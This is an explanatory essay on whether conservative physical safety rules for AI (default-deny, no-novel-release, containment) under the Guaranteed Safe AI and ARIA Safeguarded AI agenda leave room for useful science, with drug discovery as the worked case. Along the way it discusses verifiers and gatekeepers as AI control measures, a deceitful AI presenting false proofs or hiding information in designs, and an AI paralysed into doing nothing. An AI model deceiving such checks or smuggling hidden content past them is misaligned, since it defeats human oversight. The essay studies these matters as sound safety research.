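# Whether useful science remains possible under conservative physical safety specifications

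## What do conservative physical safety specifications forbid, and why propose them?

A conservative physical safety specification is a rule about the physical effects of an AI system, simple enough for someone to check and strict enough to exclude harms that nobody can model in detail, though it also excludes many harmless things. Two examples are "release no new chemical" and "do nothing that is not on this list". The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, where several researchers want mathematical checks on what a powerful system may do in the world.

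These rules can block the results people want from scientific work. Suppose an AI system designs a new antibiotic, and every test in the dish suggests that it kills bacteria that resist current drugs. A rule that nothing new may leave the building would keep the molecule inside, whether it would have cured patients or destroyed their livers. A guard with an inventory could enforce this rule without knowing any pharmacology. It appeals to people who worry about catastrophe for that reason, and a drug company would hate it for the same reason.

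### The guaranteed safe AI scheme

A rule needs a mechanism for applying it to an AI system's decisions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which every output of the AI must pass a check before it reaches the outside world. The check combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Given a proposed action, such as making ten grams of the antibiotic and posting them to a hospital, it returns what could happen next. Where the modellers do not know how a person will behave, they can list every behaviour they consider possible and require safety under each one. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety they would give. At the bottom there is no explicit model, only unexamined assumptions about the world in the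 training data. Much higher up are causal models that human experts have fully audited, and above those are models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics.

The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample in logical notation. In words, it comes to this:

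P(at least one person comes to harm if the AI acts, and would not have if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Dalrymple offers the formula as an illustration and did not write it for medicines, but it would be severe if applied to one. If a drug kills one user in a million through an allergic reaction, and a million people take it, the chance of at least one such death is about 63 per cent, more than 6,000 times the limit. The calculation leaves out the people the drug cures.

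The verifier is the program or procedure that checks whether a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest verifiers produce a formal proof, or a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The scheme leaves much of the hard work of finding such proofs to AI, but checking them is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a proof checker for general mathematics written in 300 lines of Python. The checker will reject a false proof, so a deceitful AI gains nothing by presenting one.

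A safety proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent for an error rate of one in a thousand per step, and 99.9 per cent for one in a million. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds sees substantial difficulties in the gaps between a specification, its implementation and reality. For example, a proof that the airlock software never opens both doors at once doesn't rule out a leak through a perished rubber seal. To deal with such gaps, the scheme includes monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and handing control to a simple backup if they appear.

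ARIA's programme has since changed course, which ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes to the speed of progress in frontier AI. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its new director, Nora Ammann, judges that timely international consensus on "gatekeepers", meaning checks of this kind between an AI and the world, has become less likely. Funding has shifted towards general verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann also notes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, and people still have the difficult task of reading and judging these.

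### Why draw the line at a wall

For drug discovery, the weakest part of the scheme is the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a "bioengineering agent" that checks whether the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence stays below a conservative limit. Its world model must capture "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which nobody knows for arbitrary molecules. The paper concedes in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics alone, so observation has to fill the gap. An ecosystem is harder still to model, because it contains many species whose cells nobody has studied.

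Dalrymple's proposed early applications avoid this problem. He wants fields that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", where the difficulty comes from the number of components rather than missing science. His candidates include electricity grids, supply chains, mobile networks and the optimisation of clinical trials, but not drug discovery.

An alternative to predicting what the molecule does is to control where it goes. The world model then has to cover walls, doors, air filters, drains and robot arms, all of which engineers built and can measure. The resulting rule is conservative in the technical sense that obeying it is sufficient for safety, if the rule is well chosen, but not necessary.

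Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* shows the same tradeoff in biology. Ammann argues that we can establish that a virus cannot infect people by pairing every protein its genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, then modelling whether each pair would let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, so there is no need to simulate a whole human body. If no pair would let the virus in, it is harmless to humans. Ammann grants that the test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. It would pass a virus that kills wheat, so a lot depends on which harms the rule was written to prevent.

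Containment also makes mistakes easier to undo. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and confirms that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety. In a sealed laboratory, that controller can stop the robots and keep the doors shut, but there may be no backup that can restore safety once a self-replicating organism has escaped.

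Even so, proving containment requires some knowledge of chemistry. To prove that a vessel will hold a new substance, the verifier must have grounds to rule out that the substance will dissolve the gasket or explode. This takes far less knowledge than predicting what the substance does to a liver, but more than an inventory at the door provides.

### Loud music and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis

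Dalrymple's best-known illustration of a coarse limit is a cap on the volume of a concert. A person who understands no music can be confident that a concert will not damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The example appears in *Safety First*, a forum post made up mostly of Dalrymple's statements, which he endorsed in the comments.

It rests on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden), which he first stated in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, under his online name, davidad. The hypothesis is that some set of features of possible futures, each understandable to humans, has two properties. Keeping all the features near zero makes it highly probable that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and scientifically attainable technology can keep them there. On this view, people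 could use a powerful AI after specifying a short list of limits on the worst outcomes, perhaps with a guaranteed minimum of good ones, rather than everything they value. davidad compares the list to the law, which has reduced bad conduct over the centuries by formally defining it.

Both halves of the hypothesis could fail. The list might miss a route to catastrophe, or the limits might be impossible to keep while doing anything useful, as some critics expect. The decibel example supports the first half better than the second. Most music can still be enjoyed at a lower volume, but drug discovery often aims to produce the very novelty that the limits forbid.

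The hypothesis also concerns only existential safety, not smaller harms such as a drug that gives one patient in ten thousand a rash. *Safety First* reports that Dalrymple was hopeful about limits that would hold for a few weeks, until a better solution arrived, and that relying on them for decades could be risky. He also wanted to allow a few bounded, constructive tasks, such as supplying clean water. A rule against every new substance is much stricter than the hypothesis requires, but it is proposed because nobody knows how to write a checkable rule that stops only the catastrophic ones.

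### Three rules for a laboratory

Under a *default-deny rule*, everything is forbidden unless it is on a list of permitted actions or someone has proved it safe. Tegmark and Omohundro propose this rule for dangerous machinery in general. DNA synthesis machines, drones and AI chips would not operate without the required proof. They compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy government experts before it may sell a drug, except that secure hardware would enforce the rule. Whoever wants to act bears the verification burden, the work of showing that a particular thing is safe.

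A *no-novel-release rule* only forbids substances, materials and organisms that are not already in use from leaving the laboratory. A *containment rule* allows experiments only behind barriers that keep materials and organisms in.

The rules overlap, but each permits something that another stops.

| Proposed act | Default-deny | No-novel-release | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an untested virus behind the barriers, with no proof of safety | Stops | Allows | Allows |
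| Try an unlisted mixture of ordinary fertilisers in an open field | Stops | Allows, if a mixture of old things is not new | Stops |
| Ship a new compound after its experiments have ended, with a proof of safety | Allows | Stops | Allows |
| Run a listed field trial of a familiar soil bacterium | Allows | Allows | Stops |

The no-novel-release rule doesn't cover familiar dangers. Chlorine is already in use everywhere, so a laboratory could send out a tanker of it without breaking the rule. The containment rule permits the creation of anything and relies entirely on the barriers. Default-deny avoids both weaknesses if its list is good and its proofs rest on a good world model, but nobody has such a model for a new drug. Someone worried about all these gaps would impose the three rules together, and an act would then have to pass every column of the table.

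### What counts as release, and what counts as new

*Release* here means a physical thing crossing the laboratory boundary, including into a patient's body. That last clause determines whether most drug research is allowed. Giving a volunteer a new antibiotic counts as release even if she swallows it inside the sealed building. She would carry the drug out in her blood when she went home, and it would soon reach the sewers. Keeping her inside until the last trace had gone would prevent that, but she is also one of the people the rule exists to protect.

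Dalrymple's early writing treats the body in a similar way. His limits were to protect boundaries, including a person's skin. *Safety First* quotes him as saying that such a system could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary and a treatment would have to cross it. So dosing a patient counts as release, but testing on cells or on donated tissue in a dish does not.

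Because information is not physical, sending a design out of the building does not count as release. Rules about the laboratory's own physical effects therefore can't stop someone outside from making what the design describes. The AI might also hide something in the design. Ammann suggests demanding a proof that a proposed solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only provide it or withhold it. But a drug design will seldom be the only correct one. As a weaker alternative, Ammann would cap how much information the AI's choice among solutions can carry.

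"New" is harder to define than "outside". A molecule with a structure that nobody has made before is plainly new. A different crystal form of an old drug is a less clear case, because it has the same molecules in another arrangement but may dissolve at a different rate in the gut. Bacteria mutate as they divide, so a rule that compared whole genomes letter by letter could forbid the release of yoghurt. No filter stops every molecule, so the rule also needs a threshold below which an amount counts as zero. Whoever writes the rule must settle such cases in advance or leave them to an exception route, a procedure for approving forbidden things case by case.

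### A sealed laboratory and three requests

Suppose an AI system runs a laboratory under all three rules. Robots do the handling. Supplies come in through an airlock, and only things already in use may go out. A data line carries designs and measurements to the people outside. Before any robot moves, the verifier checks whether the action is on the list of permitted ones or looks for a proof that it is safe. Now suppose the laboratory receives three requests.

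Suppose a hospital group wants a new antibiotic. The AI may design one, make it, and test it on bacteria and human cells, as long as every step is on the list or comes with a proof. Giving it to the first volunteer would count as releasing a novel substance, which the rules forbid.

Suppose a battery maker wants a new electrolyte, the material that carries charged atoms between a battery's two electrodes. Shipping the batteries also counts as release under the definition above, because each sealed can leaves the building with a new substance inside, and some cans end up in car crashes and scrapyards. The harm that the rule guards against looks more remote here, though, because nobody will swallow the electrolyte and it stays sealed in the can during normal use.

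The last request comes from a manufacturer that wants a faster production line for a drug patients already take. The laboratory can send only a plan and no material, but a hotter reactor or a different catalyst may leave traces in the factory's tablets of a by-product that the old process never produced. Someone then has to decide whether the drug, with a few parts per million of an unfamiliar impurity, is still a substance already in use.

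## What do supporters and critics say would be left?

The sealed laboratory can only partly meet each of the three requests, and supporters and critics have argued since 2022 about how much that is worth. Much of the argument took place in comment threads on forums for AI safety researchers, where people often call a system "useful" without saying for what, even though it could do one job well and fail at others. Some want knowledge from it, such as a proof or a theory of how a disease works. Others want products, such as tablets and batteries. Dalrymple originally wanted it to end what he calls the acute risk period, roughly the years in which somebody could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliable would stop them.

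### Paralysis and solar panels

When Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues announced their framework on the forums in 2024, one commenter predicted that it would lead to paralysis. Designers who are unsure what counts as safe might require every action to be acceptable under a range of specifications. The commenter expected that the AI would then either do nothing or keep the world on whichever path was least harmful under those specifications. That path might be unpleasant, because the specifications only describe what to avoid. The commenter accepted that an AI could guarantee safety by keeping some simple quantities extremely low, but expected nothing useful from such a system.

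In his reply, Dalrymple conceded much of this and called "AI system does nothing" the most likely way for the approach to fail. But he thought people could specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without causing paralysis. His example was robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. He also argued that world-changing economic growth doesn't require direct access to a general-purpose AI, because it could come from narrow deployments whose specifications people agree on.

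The robots would be useful, but they wouldn't be doing science. A no-novel-release rule would allow solar panels because they are already in use, and the hard part is proving things about animals and roofs. The example gives no reason to think the rules would allow inventing a better panel from a compound that nobody has made before.

Dalrymple proposed to address the risk of a frozen world by comparing the futures that follow the AI's intervention with those in which the goal happened to come about anyway, and penalising the difference. A plan that installed the panels and also determined the result of the next election would then score badly. He would also put time limits on the AI's objectives. The commenter replied that people want many facts about the future to be near certain even though no one has written them into the specification, so a penalty on extra certainty could count against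 those facts too. The commenter added that a time limit seems to give up any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

The commenter also doubted that a system could help in ways people had not considered and yet be unable to produce harmful output. This doubt bears more directly on science, because scientific discovery consists largely of that kind of help. A discovery could be an antibiotic that kills bacteria by an unknown mechanism, but it could also be a poison that works by one. Supporters could respond that surprises are acceptable behind the wall as long as the effects outside it are predictable. This response works for a laboratory measurement but not for a pill, which is made for its effects outside the wall.

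### What Dalrymple gave up

New science played little part in Dalrymple's original plan. In the December 2022 post, he asked for a system that could end the acute risk period without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. He described it as a stop-gap while researchers work out how to build AI that humanity could trust more deeply. At a minimum, he wanted everyone to keep enough resources to maintain their previous standard of living, which would not require any new cures.

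A commenter on that post objected to the aim itself, arguing that the central problem was building a system that gains understanding people don't already have, in whatever fields an impressive real-world task requires, without killing anyone. The commenter thought the plan risked obscuring where its large effects would come from. Dalrymple replied that the scientific stage would mostly consolidate what people already understand and fill some gaps. He expected the large effects to come from engineering done much faster than humans can manage.

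A task with a harmless-sounding specification may still require new science. Another commenter summarised part of the plan with a test task that had circulated among AI safety researchers, which is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the level of cells but not of molecules, and have no other large-scale effect. Although the specification is short, nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that managed it would have to learn a lot of new biology.

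Dalrymple's concession that a system protecting boundaries would probably not prevent cancer deaths comes from a longer explanation of his plan, not from the December 2022 post. Two other researchers published that explanation in April 2023 with his help. There he argued that existential safety requires loading very little ethics into the system. By a boundary he meant a *Markov blanket*, the set of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of a thing must pass. For a person, this is roughly the skin and the senses.

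He conceded that the system probably could not *make sure* people don't die of cancer, which is a weaker claim than saying it could never help an oncologist. In a later discussion, one commenter pointed out that surgeons rightly intrude on their patients' boundaries. Another answered that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. If the rule protects boundaries but allows consent, a lot of medicine would still be permitted. A no-novel-release rule is stricter because it applies whether or not the patient has consented.

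None of this is a serious defect for Dalrymple's purpose, because if the system prevents a catastrophe, people can cure cancer later by other means. But it is a very large defect for anyone who has cancer now or sells cancer drugs.

### The robot factory

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wanted worked examples of how the plan would allow AIs to run household robots, write software for people's computers or design objects for manufacture. His main example was a robot factory designed by a superhuman AI. He found it "quite implausible" that anyone could build and run such a factory and prove it safe with this approach. He also thought that a robot factory was about the least AIs would have to manage to be useful, and he doubted that anyone would accept the drawbacks of the constraints even if the technical parts worked.

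Besides doubting the proofs, Greenblatt was very sceptical that AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year, without people, at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. He recalled disagreeing with Dalrymple about this. Their dispute is about ability, and stronger AI could settle it in Dalrymple's favour without making the factory any easier to prove safe.

Greenblatt illustrated the difficulty with an example from computer security. When an AI proposes some code, the verifier has to rule out that running it will exploit a "zero-day", a software flaw that the defenders don't know about. If the world model can't distinguish such code from safe code, a cautious verifier must reject both, and nobody can run any code. Making the model more conservative doesn't help, because it still has to distinguish the two. Greenblatt thought this would probably take nearly as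 much intelligence as the AI itself has. Much the same argument applies to chemistry, where a verifier whose world model can't distinguish a cure from a poison must block the release of both.

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied in the discussion under the announcement. He said the world model only has to be good at predicting the variables that matter to the safety specification, within the range of outputs that the AI may produce. It doesn't have to predict everything the AI can. Engineers already work this way when they show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. Cryptographers can likewise prove a protocol unbreakable, given some assumptions, without modelling its users.

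The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann argues that a model can leave out a great deal and still serve its purpose. For safety, it must be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it need not be *complete*, which would mean that it implies everything that is true. For example, a model that predicts only that a reactor will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the reactor does, whatever the exact temperature.

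Ammann acknowledges that the springs came without any certified limit on their error, and a robot that misses a ball loses only a point. Still, the example weakens Greenblatt's case a little, because engineers could bound many of the processes in a factory in this way. Greenblatt's example seems to include two kinds of specification. One kind, such as "no robot arm enters the area where people stand", concerns the positions of arms and people, which sensors can measure. The other, such as "the robots that this factory makes will never hurt anyone", concerns what the products do for years after they leave the factory. Only the first kind looks tractable with a model that ignores most of the world.

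### Can anyone leave most of the body out?

Greenblatt replied to Skalse that the safety variables may depend on everything else. Harm can reach a person through any number of intermediate steps, so a model that predicts the harm has to predict the steps. He compared the proposal to a text predictor that only has to be accurate for lower-case letters in scientific papers, which is no easier than predicting the text in full. He also asked for an interesting case that existing tools can't verify but a new world model could.

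Skalse gave drug toxicity as an example, suggesting that a verifier with a detailed model of the human body might prove whether a given chemical could be harmful to swallow. He said nobody can do this today because no sufficiently detailed computational model exists, and even if one did, nobody could compute with it at the necessary scale. He thought AI tools might plausibly produce such a model before very long. The verifier would then catch a toxic drug even if the AI that developed it knew many things outside the model. He said such a model needs capabilities that are "narrow but deep".

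He also argued that the checker can be simpler than the thing it checks. For example, learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well. Given a model of the rules, a verifier could prove that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves, which is a much stronger assurance than having people play against it to look for weaknesses. However, the rules of chess were written by people and fit on a page, while toxicologists are still trying to find out the rules by which a liver breaks down an unfamiliar molecule.

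On this point, Greenblatt has the stronger argument about drugs. A dose of a new molecule may reach many tissues and meet thousands of proteins, and some of the damage may come from substances the body makes from it. A model of the body could safely leave out few of these steps. Skalse's case is stronger for containment rules, which concern walls, valves and doors. If his body model were ever built, the verifier could assess each drug individually, so a rule against releasing any new substance would lose much of its purpose.

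Andrew Dickson used numbers to support the pessimistic case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann considers one of the two most substantive critiques of the approach. He argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms. They chose a "minimal" cell, much simpler than a human one, to keep the problem manageable. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take nearly a billion billion times as much simulation, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one.

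The starting data would be missing as well. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists took several years to map about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. In materials research, a commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation wrote that such methods could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. Computing how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide, including quantum effects, took days on hundreds of processor cores.

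These figures are a few years old, and computing keeps improving. Dickson's claim that only a complete simulation will do is the weaker part of the argument. Ammann's test for whether a virus can enter human cells needs no simulated body, and toxicologists rule out many harmful molecules with simple tests on cells. But ruling out harmful molecules is easier than proving that one is safe. Ammann's test works by ruling out cell entry, which a virus needs to cause harm, whereas a small molecule can cause harm in many ways.

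Steve Omohundro, co-author of *Provably safe systems*, agreed in a reply to Dickson that people cannot yet tell in general whether a DNA sequence is harmful. But unlike Dickson, he concluded that where safety is unclear, people should be "incredibly conservative" and the maker must demonstrate safety. Anyone could buy a DNA synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it makes, and the smallpox sequence is public. He proposed that a governing body cryptographically sign each approved sequence and that the machines make only signed sequences. Secure hardware inside each machine would delete its own keys if someone tampered with it.

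Omohundro's proof would show that the synthesiser makes only what is on the list, but a committee or a database would still have to decide what goes on it. His reply is therefore a good answer to someone who fears smallpox but offers little to someone who wants a new gene therapy. He and Dickson agree about the state of biology, but Dickson takes it as evidence that the method will not produce the promised results, while Omohundro takes it as a reason to make less DNA until somebody can do better.

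### Knowledge without release

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, would avoid most of these difficulties by having the AI do no experiments. In *AI Scientists*, an early statement of the idea he now calls Scientist AI, he compares the system to a pure physicist who reads everything and never enters a laboratory. It studies the scientific literature and the results of experiments that humans have run, and proposes theories that fit them. It has no goals and makes no plans. Its theories could come in pieces about the length of a scientific paper, written in language people can follow, and he expects them to be valuable in fields such as healthcare and climate change.

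The system has to keep many theories in play, because almost any set of data fits more than one. It gives each theory a probability in the light of the data, with more weight on simple theories that explain the data well. Bengio would also let people use these probabilities to check the actions of other AI systems:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum covers all the theories, and if it exceeds a tiny threshold that people have chosen, the action does not go ahead. Suppose that one theory has a probability of 1 per cent, and that if it is true, the new antibiotic is certain to destroy the volunteer's liver. The total is then at least 1 per cent, which is 100 times the limit in Dalrymple's sample specification. The drug can't be given to the volunteer until someone finds evidence against that theory, but some of the best evidence about a new drug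 comes from giving it to people.

Greenblatt also saw paralysis here, asking how anyone will ever do anything if the AI must satisfy a million models at once. Skalse replied that models which differ on nearly everything can still match on what matters. A building picked at random from anywhere on earth has less than a one-in-a-million chance of having any particular floor plan, but it almost certainly has a door and a roof. This is a good answer for questions on which the models' predictions match, which may include whether a sealed vessel will hold at a given pressure. It usually doesn't help with questions such as whether an untested molecule will hurt the liver.

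Work that ends in a proof or a prediction avoids this problem, because nobody has to ingest the result. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company's older AlphaFold system predicts the shape a protein folds into, and its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures.

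No new substance left a building in either case, beyond a data centre's usual emissions. The proofs and predictions would have been just as good under all three laboratory rules. So the strongest form of the paralysis objection, that a system under such rules will do nothing useful, is wrong if knowledge counts as useful.

AlphaProof also addresses a small part of the scepticism about verification. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could check proofs about a detailed model of the world, and systems like AlphaProof make formal proofs easier to find. But a Lean proof starts from definitions that mathematicians have agreed on, and no agreed definitions exist for a liver. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that experimenters had already measured, and Bengio's scientist would also depend on experimenters. If it proposes an antibiotic, people must decide whether to make the drug and whom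 to give it to, and the risk then lies in their decisions.

*A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the separate problem that the ability to do the science may itself be dangerous. MIRI wants an international halt to frontier AI development, but the note considers what a very careful international project might do if it had to build medical AI anyway. A weak AI would read the medical literature and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. The project would then train a second AI on those facts, without any text about human psychology, programming or the wider world, and would stop at the first warning sign. MIRI thinks this could "maybe" produce cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before that sign appeared.

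The note calls every new level of excellence that the AI must reach "a safety burden". MIRI worries that an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get smarter in general, because medical facts reflect a larger world that a clever enough system will start to infer. This burden is separate from the verification burden, which concerns whether a particular drug is safe. MIRI guesses that computer programming, AI research, psychology and game theory make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine does. Bengio's scientist, by contrast, would read all of the scientific literature and may hold theories about people's intentions.

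If MIRI is right that the danger depends on what an AI is skilled at, physical rules protect against the wrong thing. AlphaProof's proofs required no physical release, but writing a proof in Lean is a kind of programming, which is first on MIRI's list of worrying skills. In MIRI's view, a medical AI that knew nothing about computers might be safer, even though its drugs would have to leave the building to be useful. MIRI offers no measurements to support its ranking and calls it a guess. It also says that it would trust only a handful of people to run such a project, and that the sensible course is not to try.

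### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are factual, and experiments could narrow them. To test Skalse's hope for a body model, researchers could give the model molecules whose effects on humans are already known but absent from its data. They would need to count both the harmful molecules it passes and the harmless ones it refuses, because a model could avoid every dangerous mistake by refusing everything. The factory could begin as a small prototype. Greenblatt wanted early prototypes because he expected them to fail and thought it better to find out soon. One of the two researchers who wrote the 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan later said the lack of prototypes was their main concern. ARIA has since invited some in settings such as Atari games, which are much simpler than a chemical plant.

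MIRI and Bengio also disagree on a factual question, namely whether a system can become excellent at science without acquiring dangerous goals and abilities. Testing this directly would mean building the system, which MIRI believes could kill everyone.

Other disagreements would remain even if all the facts were known. In the 2022 post, davidad says that if one of his assumptions fails, he expects people to notice before deployment, so that the attempt ends in "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive can accept a high chance of a flop, but a hospital group waiting for an antibiotic can't, because a flop would leave it without the drug.

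In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AIs only for tasks whose solutions they could formally verify as sound and unique. That fraction is close to *retained value*, the share of unconstrained AI's economic value that constrained AI still delivers. It is the most important number for products, but it matters much less for ending the acute risk period. A system that could do only 1 per cent of the work might be enough to end that period if that 1 per cent included securing the world's critical infrastructure, which is one of the benefits Ammann hopes for.

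## How far could AI speed up drug discovery if nothing new may leave the laboratory?

Retained value is hard to measure for science as a whole, but drug discovery is a good place to try because companies and regulators record how long each stage takes and how many drugs fail at it.

### Where the rules stop a new drug

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. Researchers or AI systems look for one in genetic data, tissue samples and published papers. Then they design a molecule that should bind to it. Both stages are computation, so none of the three rules restricts them.

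Next, somebody has to make a few milligrams of the molecule. All three rules allow this behind the barriers, as long as the reaction is on the default-deny list or comes with a proof. The same applies to tests on cells and animals, but the animals' bedding and carcasses contain the new compound, which the laboratory must destroy inside or store indefinitely.

The first human dose breaks all three rules, because dosing a volunteer counts as release and nobody can prove that the molecule is safe. It also begins the first of three trial phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives their usual sizes, taken from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000.

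Once the trials are over, the containment rule no longer applies, because selling tablets isn't an experiment. But the no-novel-release rule still applies. Read strictly, it blocks a new drug permanently, because a substance counts as "already in use" only after people have used it, and the rule forbids them to start.

Patients excrete the drug, or what their bodies turn it into, and some of it reaches rivers. Trials on people reveal little about the effects on wildlife. In South Asia, farmers gave cattle the painkiller diclofenac, and the vultures that ate the carcasses died of kidney failure, until more than nine in ten were gone. A rule against releasing anything new would have allowed this, because people had been taking diclofenac for years.

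| Stage | Default-deny | No-novel-release | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target in data | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Design a molecule | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Make milligrams | Needs listing or proof | Allows | Allows |
| Test on cells and animals | Needs listing or proof | Allows | Allows |
| Give the first human dose | Stops, as no proof exists | Stops | Stops |
| Run later trials | Stops, as no proof exists | Stops | Stops |
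| Manufacture for sale | Needs listing or proof | Stops | Allows |
| Excretion by patients | Needs listing or proof | Stops | Allows |

### How much time is there to save?

How far AI could speed up drug discovery depends on who must follow the rules. If everyone must, no new drug reaches a patient, however fast the laboratory works. If the rules apply only to the AI system's own laboratory, people outside can make the molecule from its design and test it under ordinary drug law. The AI then speeds up the stages done inside its laboratory, and the rest take as long as they do now.

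If a drug takes T years in all, w of them behind the wall, and AI makes those w years k times faster, the overall gain is:

gain = T / (w/k + T − w)

Suppose that developing a drug takes 12 years, 5 of which are spent on work that can stay inside the laboratory. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes six months and the whole process takes 7.5 years, a 1.6-fold speedup. If AI did that work instantly, the process would still take seven years, a speedup of about 1.7-fold.

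Published figures give a smaller gain. Santoro (2026), writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, says it traditionally takes four to six years to get from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for its first safety tests. RAPS, a professional body for drug regulation specialists, gives 2.3 years for Phase 1 human trials, 3.6 for Phase 2, 3.3 for Phase 3 and 1.3 for the regulator's review, a total of 10.5 years. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* divides the time differently, with about six years for discovery, two to three for preclinical work (the laboratory and animal tests before human trials), four to seven for trials and six to twelve months for review. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

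| Figures | Years inside | Years outside | Total if inside is 10× faster | Gain | Gain if inside is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Santoro and RAPS | 5 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| The Scientist | 8.5 | 6.25 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The middle row is probably nearest the truth. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), Brian O'Dwyer of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The Scientist's figure of four to seven years may leave out the gaps between trials. Santoro's figure excludes the animal safety tests, but adding a year for them raises the gain only from 1.4 to 1.5. A tenfold speedup is also generous for some of the work inside the laboratory, because a six-month toxicity study in rats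 takes six months even if an AI runs it.

AI could also shorten some of the time spent outside the laboratory without breaking the rules, because choosing hospitals, finding suitable patients and drafting applications are all work with information. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and O'Dwyer thinks AI may be most valuable for coordinating a drug's progress from one trial to the next. If better planning cut two years from the 10.5 spent outside the laboratory in the middle row, and work inside went ten times faster, the overall speed-up would rise to a factor of 1.7, more than an infinitely fast laboratory could achieve alone.

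O'Dwyer's company sells this kind of help, and others expect less. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that he feared AI would be used only for easy jobs such as statistics and medical writing, and not for the hard work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. Peter Coveney, a computational chemist at University College London, estimated in Science Friday's *AI Was Supposed To Discover New Drugs. Where Are They?* (2025) that AI might be cutting the time from ten years to nine.

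### Rentosertib

The best real test of this arithmetic is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs until the patient can't breathe. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the preclinical work took about 18 months, compared with the typical four to five years. Phase 1 began in 2021. Santoro puts the cost of reaching a candidate at about $2.6 million. The usual estimate for bringing one drug to market, including the cost of failures, is $2.6 billion.

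After that the drug advanced at an ordinary pace. *Redefining drug discovery* describes the next trial, Phase 2a, in which 71 patients at 21 sites in China took rentosertib or a placebo. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. That is encouraging in a disease where the lungs normally only get worse. But the trial was short, and each group was small because the 71 patients were split between three dosing schedules and a placebo.

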